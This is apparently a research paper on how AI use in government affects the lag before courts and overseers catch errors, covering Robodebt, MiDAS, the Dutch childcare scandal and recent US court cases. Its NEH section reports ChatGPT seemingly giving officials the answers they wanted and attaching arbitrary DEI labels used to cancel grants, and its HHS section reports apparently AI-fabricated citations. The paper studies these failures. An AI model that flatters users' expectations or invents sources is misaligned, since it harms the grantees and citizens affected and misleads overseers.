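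Describing AI as an employee may also affect how well people review its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,261 finance and personnel managers to review documents with planted errors. They told some managers that an "AI tool" had produced the documents and others that an "AI employee" had. In the March version of the paper, the researchers found no significant difference in errors caught across the whole sample, although Fortune (2026) reported that the "AI employee" group found fewer. But among the 23 percent of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those told that an AI employee had produced the documents caught 16 percent fewer errors, a drop of about 7 percentage points. They also asked for another review 44 percent more often, which would add to other reviewers' work.

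Professionals may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Researchers found weak bias or none when experts did work that matched their real jobs. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive computer-generated risk scores for defendants, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This eases the concern about automation bias, but a judge who isn't influenced by a tool also doesn't gain much accuracy from it.

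The Los Angeles trial falls in the middle. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. Overall, its correct advice helped them more than its mistakes hurt them. The assistant quoted the source, which probably helped students catch mistakes, and a reviewer who gets only a conclusion would have a harder time doing so.

### Drafters and reviewers compared

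AI tools seem to help people who produce documents at least as much as people who check them. A reviewer who needs 25.9 percent less time can review about 35 percent more files in an hour. That is just below the range of 38 to 140 percent that Schwarcz and colleagues found on tasks that were mostly writing. The comparison is rough because the trials used different tools and measures, and because a lawyer at an audit office drafts documents too.

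Worledge and colleagues warn that companies that buy debts may use AI to file more claims. If filings rose by more than about 35 percent, the Los Angeles court would have less time for each case even with the assistant. Corporate accountants, whose work auditors have to question, are also gaining from AI. CFO Dive reports that Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie studied 79 small and medium-sized companies and found that AI especially complemented the judgment of the most experienced accountants.

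A drafter also chooses what the reviewer sees. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) found that models included different facts in a case summary, and slanted it differently, depending on the legal role they were assigned. If a ministry supplies its own AI summary of a 3,000-page record, a court that relies on it may never learn what the ministry left out. The court could generate its own summary, but only from the documents it has. The Los Angeles assistant can flag a missing contract because the law requires one, but it cannot detect that an official withheld an email nobody outside the agency knows about.

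Experiments on single tasks also leave out hearings and deliberation. The earlier example of a 100-day court case assumed that AI couldn't shorten 60 of the days but made the rest of the work ten times faster. With the saving from the Los Angeles experiment instead, the other 40 days shrink to about 30, and the case takes about 90 days. A 100-day agency decision with only ten days that AI can't shorten would take about 75 days at the lower drafting gain and 48 at the higher one.

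## Case records: how long checks took on earlier automated systems

Public inquiries and court records can show how long a government carries on after somebody has found a fault in its system, which experiments on how quickly reviewers find faults cannot measure. Unusually full records exist for three systems older than generative AI: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in the American state of Michigan, and the system behind the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. These systems used arithmetic, fixed rules and statistical scores, and all three led officials to demand money back from people on benefits.

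These systems are famous because they failed. Few people would know the name of one that an auditor had stopped after three weeks. The records can therefore show where the time went in some very bad cases, but not how often checks on automation come too late or how long a typical check takes.

### Robodebt

Some Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earned in each fortnight, so recipients report their income every two weeks. The tax office knows what employers paid them, but often only as a total for the year. From July 2015 the government spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, and if the average was higher than a person had reported, it sent a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income. Some people didn't reply, and others couldn't find payslips that were several years old. In both cases the government assumed that they had earned the average in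 every fortnight and sent a second letter with the debt.

Suppose a casual shop worker is employed all year but gets shifts in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns $2,000 in each of those and claims no benefit. In the other 13 she earns nothing and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under the rule invented for this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

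| | What happened | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income in each fortnight on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $650 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The tax record and her reports are both accurate. The debt appears because her benefit depends on when she earned the money, and averaging discards that information. Someone who earned the same wage every fortnight would get a correct result. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford spotted the problem in 2017 and thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

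The government raised at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures come from *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy J, 2021), the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement of the victims' class action. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had reason to doubt the debts it calculated. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those people may have owed a different amount rather than nothing, but a debt based only on averaged tax data was invalid even if the amount was correct.

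The first warning came in late 2014, before the scheme started, when lawyers at a second ministry, the Department of Social Services, advised that averaging might not be lawful. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from the cabinet proposal, which said that the way officials calculated overpayments would not change. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016, and by December public complaints were mounting.

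### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared employers' records with unemployment claims and flagged any that disagreed. It then automatically sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with ten days to reply, according to the court text of *Cahoo v. SAS Inst* on vLex. The system found fraud if the claimant gave certain answers or failed to return the form, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). It could then collect the money by intercepting tax refunds and taking part of people's wages, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan explained.

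According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the state has acknowledged wrongly accusing at least 20,000 people and possibly as many as 40,000. The same report puts the error rate as high as 93 percent and describes fourfold penalties.

The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) gives dates for two cases. On 3 December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. He sued on 9 September 2015, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", 301 days after making them. Teddy Broe waited 477 days for the agency to reverse its findings against him. It had sent its notices to an online account he had stopped checking because he no longer received benefits.

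### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax administration settles the final amount after the year ends. From 2013 its benefits office used a statistical model to score applications for risk. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the applications with the highest scores went to an official, who had to review each one without knowing why the model had scored it so high. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful in 2020.

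The official then asked for documents. If a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill, the office could reclaim the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €9,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all €9,000. An error rate like Robodebt's is of little use here, because the harm often came from the rule itself, even when the office applied it correctly.

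Human investigators also pursued whole groups of parents. In 2014 they suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the office stopped payments to about 300 families who used it. The parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, were the first to complain. The National Ombudsman took up their case in 2017, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws and two members of parliament pursued it from 2018. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

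### The dates compared

The table lists the same five types of date as the example of the invented benefits agency, from the action to the remedy. The Dutch column follows the Eindhoven families because the wider scandal has no clear start date.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 1 July 2015: large-scale averaging begins | Late 2013: the system starts | 2014: the office stops payments to about 300 families |
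| Discovery | December 2016: public complaints gather | By early 2015: claimants protest | August 2017: the National Ombudsman reports |
| Interim relief | No scheme-wide order | No scheme-wide order | No scheme-wide order |
| Final decision | 27 November 2019: a court declares a test debt invalid | No verdict; in July 2022 a court lets the damages claim proceed | 23 October 2019: the highest administrative court abandons the all-or-nothing rule |
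| Actual remedy | Most refunds by late 2020; last compensation due in July 2028 | First refunds from late 2015; $20 million settlement in October 2022 | First compensation in late 2019; most families from 2021 |
| Lag until the harm first stopped or went into reverse | 4 years 4 months | Just under 2 years | About 5 years |

The discovery dates are the least certain, because individual victims knew much earlier that something was wrong. The lags in the last row are also only rough averages, since some Australians won their own appeals within months, while others will have waited 13 years for the last of their money.

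MiDAS has the shortest lag because the agency itself switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, before Bauserman sued. The courts then took almost seven years to rule that he could bring his lawsuit.

### Where the time went

Robodebt took so long to end mostly because officials resisted what they were told. The best chance to stop it came in early 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, opened an inquiry. The Department of Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal warning. It then sent the warning with a new opinion that supported averaging, and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the scheme to address the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report gave substantial weight to the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the report in their defence, which helped the scheme survive.

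More than six years passed before anyone publicly established who was responsible. In July 2023 the Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, found that three Social Services officials had misled the Ombudsman, according to the Attorney-General's Department. It also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). On 11 March 2026 the NACC announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, according to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, and the other had misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

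The government was also slow to end debts based solely on averaging. On 27 March 2019, government lawyers advised in a draft that a woman challenging her debt had good prospects. Officials took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, who gave an opinion on 24 September. The minister heard of it 35 days later, and the government announced the end of these debts on 19 November. This was 237 days after the draft advice, and faster legal research would have saved very few of those days.

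The obscurity of rulings against the Robodebt scheme also helped it continue. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which can overturn individual decisions, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases. That was about one ruling for every 15,000 people with an unlawful debt. The government neither followed these rulings generally nor appealed against them. The Congressional Research Service was concerned that narrow remedies would allow the US government to do the same. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the tribunal's important first-instance rulings on social security so that other claimants could find them.

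Hidden documents also distorted decisions about compensation. When Murphy approved a A$112 million settlement in 2021, he saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think of it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission later released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 another judge set the old settlement aside and approved a new one worth up to A$548.5 million more (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). In the Netherlands, one of the tax administration's own lawyers advised in a March 2017 memo that it should compensate the Eindhoven parents, but parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020.

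Many victims could not have gone to court alone. Murphy doubted that anyone could have brought the class action if the law firm had not worked on a no-win, no-fee basis. In Michigan a third plaintiff, Karl Williams, lost his claim because he missed a six-month deadline. The Australian government knew from its 2015 pilot how many people would fail to defend themselves, because about 60 percent did not respond to its attempts to contact them.

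The courts' own pace added much less to the delay in Australia than in Michigan. Deanna Amato challenged her Robodebt on 6 June 2019 and obtained a court declaration 174 days later, after the government conceded. An earlier claim by Madeleine Masterton might have settled the question sooner, but officials recalculated her debt within five days of her filing and tried to avoid a ruling on income averaging. In Michigan, the *Bauserman* case went to the state's supreme court twice, on appeals over the filing deadline and the right to claim damages. A separate federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, shrank to four plaintiffs after a court refused to let it proceed as a class action, and the agency's supervisors won it in 2023 (Sutton, 2023).

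The highest administrative court in the Netherlands had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years. Even parents who appealed promptly with a good lawyer could expect to lose, so faster hearings would not have helped them.

Volume explains little of the delay in any of these cases. Complaints did strain the Australian department's staff, but one good test case was enough to show what was wrong with averaging, without anyone reading all 433,000 files.

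### What automation added

In Robodebt's first year, staff applied the averages manually. The online system started in July 2016. In 2017 the minister restored a manual step before averaging, and the scheme ran for more than two years after that. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff. A determined government could therefore have run the same scheme on paper, and misleading cabinet and the Ombudsman did not require a computer.

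Automation let the government reach far more people. Before that, staff seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the figure was reliable. Over its life, the scheme raised unlawful debts against an average of about 270 new people a day. At that rate, it would have added some 15,000 more people in the 56 days between the Solicitor-General's opinion and the announcement, though this is a rough estimate because it relies on an average. The case supports the claim that automation makes a given lag more harmful, but it is much weaker evidence that automation makes the lag longer.

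Scale may even have led to earlier discovery. The online system caused far more outcry within five months of its launch than the manual process had in a year, perhaps because a mistake that affects thousands of households at once is hard to dismiss as bad luck.

Michigan offers the closest thing to a direct comparison between software and staff. The agency's own review of 62,784 fraud findings, finished in 2017, found that 85 percent of those made by software alone were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those where a person had been involved. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so we can't attribute the whole gap to automation. Still, human reviewers seem to have prevented many false accusations, though they let many others through. The Dutch officials were in a worse position to object because they saw a risk score without the reasons for it.

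## Court records: AI-assisted government decisions in the United States

A New York court case has produced a similarly full record of how American officials used a chatbot. In early April 2025 the federal government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), an agency that pays for research, archives and public history. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. Her opinion quotes the officials' emails, spreadsheets and testimony, and the prompt one of them gave to ChatGPT. Such records are rare because few government decisions reach a judge who makes officials hand over their files.

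### Three weeks in spring 2025

Applications to the NEH normally go through panels of expert reviewers, the agency's staff and a council of 26 private citizens before the chairman decides. Chairmen have accepted the council's advice more than 90 percent of the time. The agency almost never took a grant back. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could recall it happening in only "a couple" of cases, when the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

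In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and what he called gender ideology. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants made since President Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team in the president's office, met the NEH's leaders. Both men were in their twenties and had no earlier experience of government or of managing grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

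Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He instructed it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and explain in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he admitted that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

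Some of ChatGPT's answers were bizarre. It answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes, with an explanation that only described the project and added "#DEI". It also answered "Yes" for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, because they would provide insight into Jewish thought. A series of discussions about Chinese American veterans got a "Yes", while a similar programme involving veterans in West Texas got a "No" because it "focuses on veterans".

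McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what answers Fox wanted and given them to him. The "No" for West Texas shows that it did not always do so. The words "at all" may explain many of the mistakes, because almost any project about people relates to diversity in some way.

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the lists he used to pick grants for cancellation. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received a list without being told where the explanations came from. He later testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. He could see that some of the explanations were poor. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare any project whose explanation showed no connection to DEI, and added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Between 1 and 3 April DOGE sent out the cancellation notices from an email address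 outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

### What AI added

Canceling 1,400 grants in three weeks was fast, but ChatGPT probably saved only a few days. Fox's spreadsheet of results has about 1,160 rows. A person spending two minutes on each description would have needed about 39 hours, and NEH staff had already rated the grants without a chatbot.

DOGE saved far more time by not consulting the experts or the council and not checking whether recipients had broken their terms. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". Writers on AI and executive power expect machines to remove this kind of bureaucratic friction, but here two people removed much of it by ignoring the official who objected.

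The chatbot may not have changed many outcomes either. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, under 3%. McMahon found that officials had cancelled grants because of a perceived link to DEI and because the previous administration had awarded them. Some recipients lost their grants without any DEI label. Officials who wanted what McDonald called "a clean slate" would probably have cancelled most of the labelled ones too, whatever ChatGPT answered. For many grants, they seem to have used its answer to justify a decision they would have made anyway.

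That reason still had legal consequences. In hundreds of cases ChatGPT had plainly answered "Yes" only because a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected trait. For example, it flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Fox testified that he agreed with that answer. McMahon held that when a government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own. The ruling would therefore not help an official who blames a chatbot's recommendation, as New York's governors once blamed their council.

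### Thirteen months from notices to judgment

The grantees knew at once that they had lost their money, but took much longer to learn how officials had chosen them.

| Date | What happened | Days since 1 April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | 1–3 April 2025: DOGE sends the notices | 0 |
| Discovery | 1–3 April: grantees learn of the cancellations. After 18 December: the government hands over documents about ChatGPT | 0 for the cancellations, more than 261 for the use of AI |
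| Interim relief | 25 July 2025: McMahon suspends the cancellations and stops the NEH from giving the money to anyone else | 115 |
| Final decision | 7 May 2026: McMahon rules the cancellations unlawful | 401 |
| Actual remedy | The judgment orders the government to withdraw the notices but does not order immediate payment | No date set |

Scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and several grantees followed on 12 May. The associations asked for interim relief on 14 May, and Judge McMahon granted it 72 days later. She did not need to know about ChatGPT to do so, because the cancellations already looked like punishment for the views expressed in the projects.

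The next stage was slower. The government produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, but they did not show who had chosen the grants or how. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a government shutdown halted the case in October. On 18 December McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest, and it eventually produced about 3,700 more documents. She had to repeat the order on 13 February 2026, telling the lawyers, "I am quite tired of your discovery disputes."

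The associations asked for a final judgment on 6 March, and McMahon delivered a 143-page opinion 62 days later. The earlier stretch between her interim ruling and that request lasted 224 days, and the fight over documents took up much of that time. AI could have helped the plaintiffs' lawyers read the 3,700 documents, but it could not have made the government hand them over. Robodebt lasted as long as it did partly because officials also withheld the most important papers.

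The judgment came too late for some grantees to do their work as planned. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 to write a book about a temple theft in 1962. She said the NEH had required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and McMahon ruled a week after that period ended.

The interim order kept the funds from going to anyone else, but it did not give grantees their money. McMahon wrote in May 2026 that the cancellations "remain in effect" and that the plaintiffs were still without their grants. By then, the oversight lag for them had exceeded 401 days.

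### Why winning did not mean payment

The obstacle was how American courts divide their work. Under the Tucker Act, anyone seeking more than $10,000 from the federal government under a contract generally has to go to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money, but it has no general power to order an agency to stop doing something, as ordinary federal courts can. The government argued that a cancelled grant was a broken contract and that the humanities case therefore belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

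McMahon disagreed because the plaintiffs were relying on the Constitution and on the limits of DOGE's authority. She could declare the cancellations void and order the government to withdraw the notices. But she said her order did not require immediate payment or decide whether any contract entitled a grantee to money. A grantee the agency still refused to pay might need a second lawsuit.

The two lawsuits may have to run one after the other. The Court of Federal Claims cannot hear a claim while the same plaintiff has a case based on substantially the same facts pending elsewhere. McMahon quoted Justice Amy Coney Barrett's observation in another grants case that plaintiffs may have to proceed "sequentially rather than simultaneously". The second case would then have to wait for the first to end, however quickly both judges work.

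The plaintiffs had also appealed McMahon's July 2025 dismissal of their claims about the NEH's closed offices and programmes. After the final ruling, the lead plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies, wrote that an appeals court would hear that dispute on 29 May 2026 (ACLS (2026)).

### The record and the single ruling

The use of ChatGPT also helped the plaintiffs by leaving a written reason beside each grant. McMahon could repeatedly quote explanations based on a project's connection with Black, Jewish or Asian American people, or with women. If Fox had judged the descriptions himself, he might have written only "yes" or "no" in a column.

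In July 2025 McMahon thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE had acted without legal authority, but they won on that point after she saw the new evidence in emails, spreadsheets and testimony. They had also added a claim of unlawful discrimination, and the ChatGPT explanations were central to it.

The record of conversations between the people involved is less complete. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and some of their messages disappeared. The associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She refused because the surviving record was "damning enough" and because nobody had proved that the officials meant to keep evidence from the plaintiffs.

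This advantage depends on how officials use the software. Fox left a record because he pasted the answers into spreadsheets, and the plaintiffs saw it only because a judge insisted. An official who expects a lawsuit could write a more careful prompt or delete the results. Ordinary emails also provided much of the evidence in this case. One from McDonald, saying "it's your decision," was better evidence of who was in charge than anything ChatGPT wrote.

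When a court requires the government to hand over records, those records can also alert other overseers to problems. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the plaintiffs gave material to the *New York Times* and posted videos of the officials' testimony on YouTube. The government asked McMahon to have the videos removed, and she ordered the plaintiffs to try to take them down while she considered the request. She refused it on 23 March 2026, partly because the material concerned the official conduct of public employees.

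The cancellations were also easy to reverse together. The government argued that a court would have to examine each grant separately to decide whether it involved DEI. McMahon replied that the many wrong labels supported the opposite conclusion, because they showed that nobody had examined the grants individually before cancelling them, so she did not need to do so to judge the cancellations. She certified a class action, one of the ways courts can still grant relief to a whole group after *CASA*. Her judgment covered the class and the associations' members, but not the grants to state humanities councils, which are at issue in a separate case in Oregon.

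A single ruling was possible because DOGE had applied the same crude process to everyone. More capable AI might make such rulings harder to win. If an agency had a model read every full application and write a different, plausible reason for cancelling each grant, the government could argue more convincingly that each of the 1,400 people needed a separate hearing. The plaintiffs would need the prompts to show that one hidden instruction had produced all the reasons.

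### Missing studies in a health department notice

A second case shows how little a court may learn about AI early in a lawsuit. Since 2010, Congress has funded a Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) programme to reduce teenage pregnancy. On 23 June 2026, HHS published new grant conditions that would require recipients to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about understanding how a healthy body works. Three days later, HHS ended nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profits sued on 14 July.

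In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the plaintiffs' side checked the seven articles that the notices cited on body literacy and could not find five of them as cited. Two seemed to be entirely invented, and the other three had titles resembling those of real articles in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that the notices referred to studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims made for them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

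That remark expresses a suspicion, and Cooper did not find that anybody at HHS had used AI. People can also invent or garble citations. To settle the question, the plaintiffs would need drafts, prompts or testimony like those in the humanities case, which took a court order and several months to get. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) is therefore too strong. The article does give some grounds for suspicion, noting that a health report HHS released in May 2025 also cited studies that readers could not find.

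Cooper had other reasons for doubting the policy besides the missing studies. He thought it was probably too vague to follow, because HHS banned material that would "normalize" teenage sex without explaining what that meant. HHS had also offered no evidence for requiring every recipient to teach abstinence, and Congress had set aside separate money for that purpose. These objections would also apply to a policy that officials had written without AI.

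Still, checking citations gets no harder when AI does the drafting. Anyone with access to a library can look up seven articles in an afternoon, and a false one immediately casts doubt on the rest of the document. It takes much longer to find out whether body literacy lessons prevent pregnancies. If agencies start drafting whole regulations with AI, overseers could begin by checking the references. But a better model would cite real studies, and overseers would then have to read them to check the document's claims.

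*Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) stopped HHS from carrying out the policy while the case continued. It came on 19 August, 57 days after HHS published its conditions and 36 days after the plaintiffs sued. Cooper did not restore the grants HHS had ended, because he was unsure whether that request belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. One plaintiff had already started laying off staff.

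HHS had already issued a notice with some of the same requirements in July 2025, and another judge cancelled it that October. The department put several of them into the new conditions the following June, so its opponents had to go back to court. An agency can make its opponents start over in this way without AI, but AI could make it easier to do repeatedly, since each attempt requires a new document with new reasons.

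### A comparison without AI: the Pentagon and Anthropic

Comparing these cases with a government decision not known to have been made with AI helps show how much AI contributed to these delays. One such decision is the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in February 2026, although the dispute was about AI. President Trump also told agencies across the government to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued in two courts.

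In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks. On 27 August she ruled that most of them were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, given the company no proper notice and failed to follow its own procedures for the designation. At a hearing in July, she had said that the record had "gotten worse for the government" after the release of emails between Anthropic's chief executive and a Pentagon official, which shows that damaging records can emerge without a chatbot.

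| | Humanities grants | Teen pregnancy policy | Anthropic, California case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's part in the decision | Proved | Suspected | None known |
| From action to interim relief | 115 days | 57 days | Weeks |
| From action to final ruling | 401 days | Still pending when the judge gave interim relief | About six months |
| What the interim order did | Protected the money but did not order payment | Blocked the new policy but did not restore ended grants | Suspended the measures against the company |

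The case with proven AI use was the slowest, but AI does not explain why. The plaintiffs took a month to sue, the judge took more than two months to rule on interim relief, and the government then resisted producing its records. Unlike individual scholars, Anthropic had the money to fight in two courts at once. Three cases are also far too few to establish a pattern.

The kind of relief available seems to matter more. Anthropic needed the government to stop doing something, and one order could achieve that. The humanities scholars needed the government to resume paying them, which McMahon did not order. The teen pregnancy case involved both kinds of relief, and Cooper blocked the new policy in eight weeks but did not restore the ended grants.

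Anthropic's other lawsuit shows how much can depend on the legal route. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic had won quick relief against one designation, while another from the same dispute stood.

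Interim relief also has to arrive before the actor finishes, and AI could leave courts much less time to grant it. HHS planned to fund its new grants with the money that would have supported the old ones. Applications closed on 23 July, and the department had not yet chosen the winners when Cooper ruled 27 days later. If it had used AI to score the applications overnight and sent out the awards that week, much of the money might have been committed before he could protect it.

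## Adoption data: how much has institutional inertia slowed governments?

The DOGE officials bypassed the usual procedure and cancelled the humanities grants with little more than a chatbot and a spreadsheet. Most government work is slower, because an agency has to buy software, check its security, train people to use it and fit it into procedures that legislators set long before ChatGPT existed. If this institutional inertia is strong enough, AI hardly speeds governments up, and the first premise of the oversight-lag argument fails.

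### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change society profoundly but gradually. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they restated their argument that AI brings benefits and risks only when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the AI system, so developers can't remove them by building a better model. Somebody has to turn the model into a useful product, and people have to learn to use it. Organisations and laws may then have to change, which is harder to predict because many people have to agree. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool, which counts as widely adopted only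 when law firms take it up in large numbers. As a government example, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are now obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if models improve rapidly, so they wrote that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Data on adoption might therefore help settle the dispute, even though better models can't.

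Budget timing, approval rules and a shortage of specialists are all obstacles to AI adoption in the US government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which draws partly on interviews with technologists from eight agencies, notes that budgeting starts a year and a half before the financial year, so an agency has to guess what AI will be able to do long before it can pay for any. A major change to an approved system can trigger a new security assessment. If the agency wants to survey the public about a tool, getting permission may take six to nine months. It also has few specialists, because fewer than 3 percent of the roughly 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 mention AI skills.

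People who expect slow change can also argue that drafting is rarely the main cause of delay in government, and that the law sets minimum times for many decisions. Federal rulemaking is a good test of both claims because agencies must follow published steps, and some officials have promised to use AI to complete them much faster.

### Two plans to write rules with AI

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 employees how Google's language model Gemini could draft regulations. The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to ProPublica, which obtained records and interviewed six staff members. The next month the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that getting a draft rule from Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, and "We're flooding the zone." He wanted the department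 to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

The demonstration fell short of the promise. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations and become legally binding.

A DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025, which the *Washington Post* obtained, described an AI tool that would scan about 200,000 federal regulations for any that the law no longer required. CDO Magazine's *DOGE’s “Deregulation” AI Tool Aims to Slash 50% of Federal Regulations* (2025) gives the goal as eliminating half of the regulations by January 2026. DOGE said it had already used the tool to complete "decisions on 1,083 regulatory sections", according to an extract from the *Post*'s report in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*.

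FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the plan for SweetREX, a version of the tool, at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). The software would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend whether to keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Lawyers would review the recommendations and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made elimination "the default case", so anyone who wanted to keep a provision had to write down why. The reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told staff to type their changes into the yellow cells of a spreadsheet, and a language model would then apply them to the draft rule. Bureaucratic friction normally protects existing rules because repealing them takes work, but under this system staff had to do extra work to keep them.

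### The steps after the draft

A draft is only the start of an American regulation. The table shows the usual route for a significant rule.

| Step | Time it takes | How far AI could shorten it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agency drafts the proposal and its justification | 30 days under the Transportation plan, often many months now | A lot, if the evidence already exists |
| White House office reviews the draft | Normally up to 90 days | Partly |
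| Public comments on the proposal | Usually 30 to 60 days | Not at all |
| Agency answers comments and writes the final rule | No fixed time | A lot |
| White House office reviews the final rule | Normally up to 90 days | Partly |
| Published rule waits to take effect | Generally at least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule | Not at all |
| Opponents sue | Months or years, often with the rule in force | Little |

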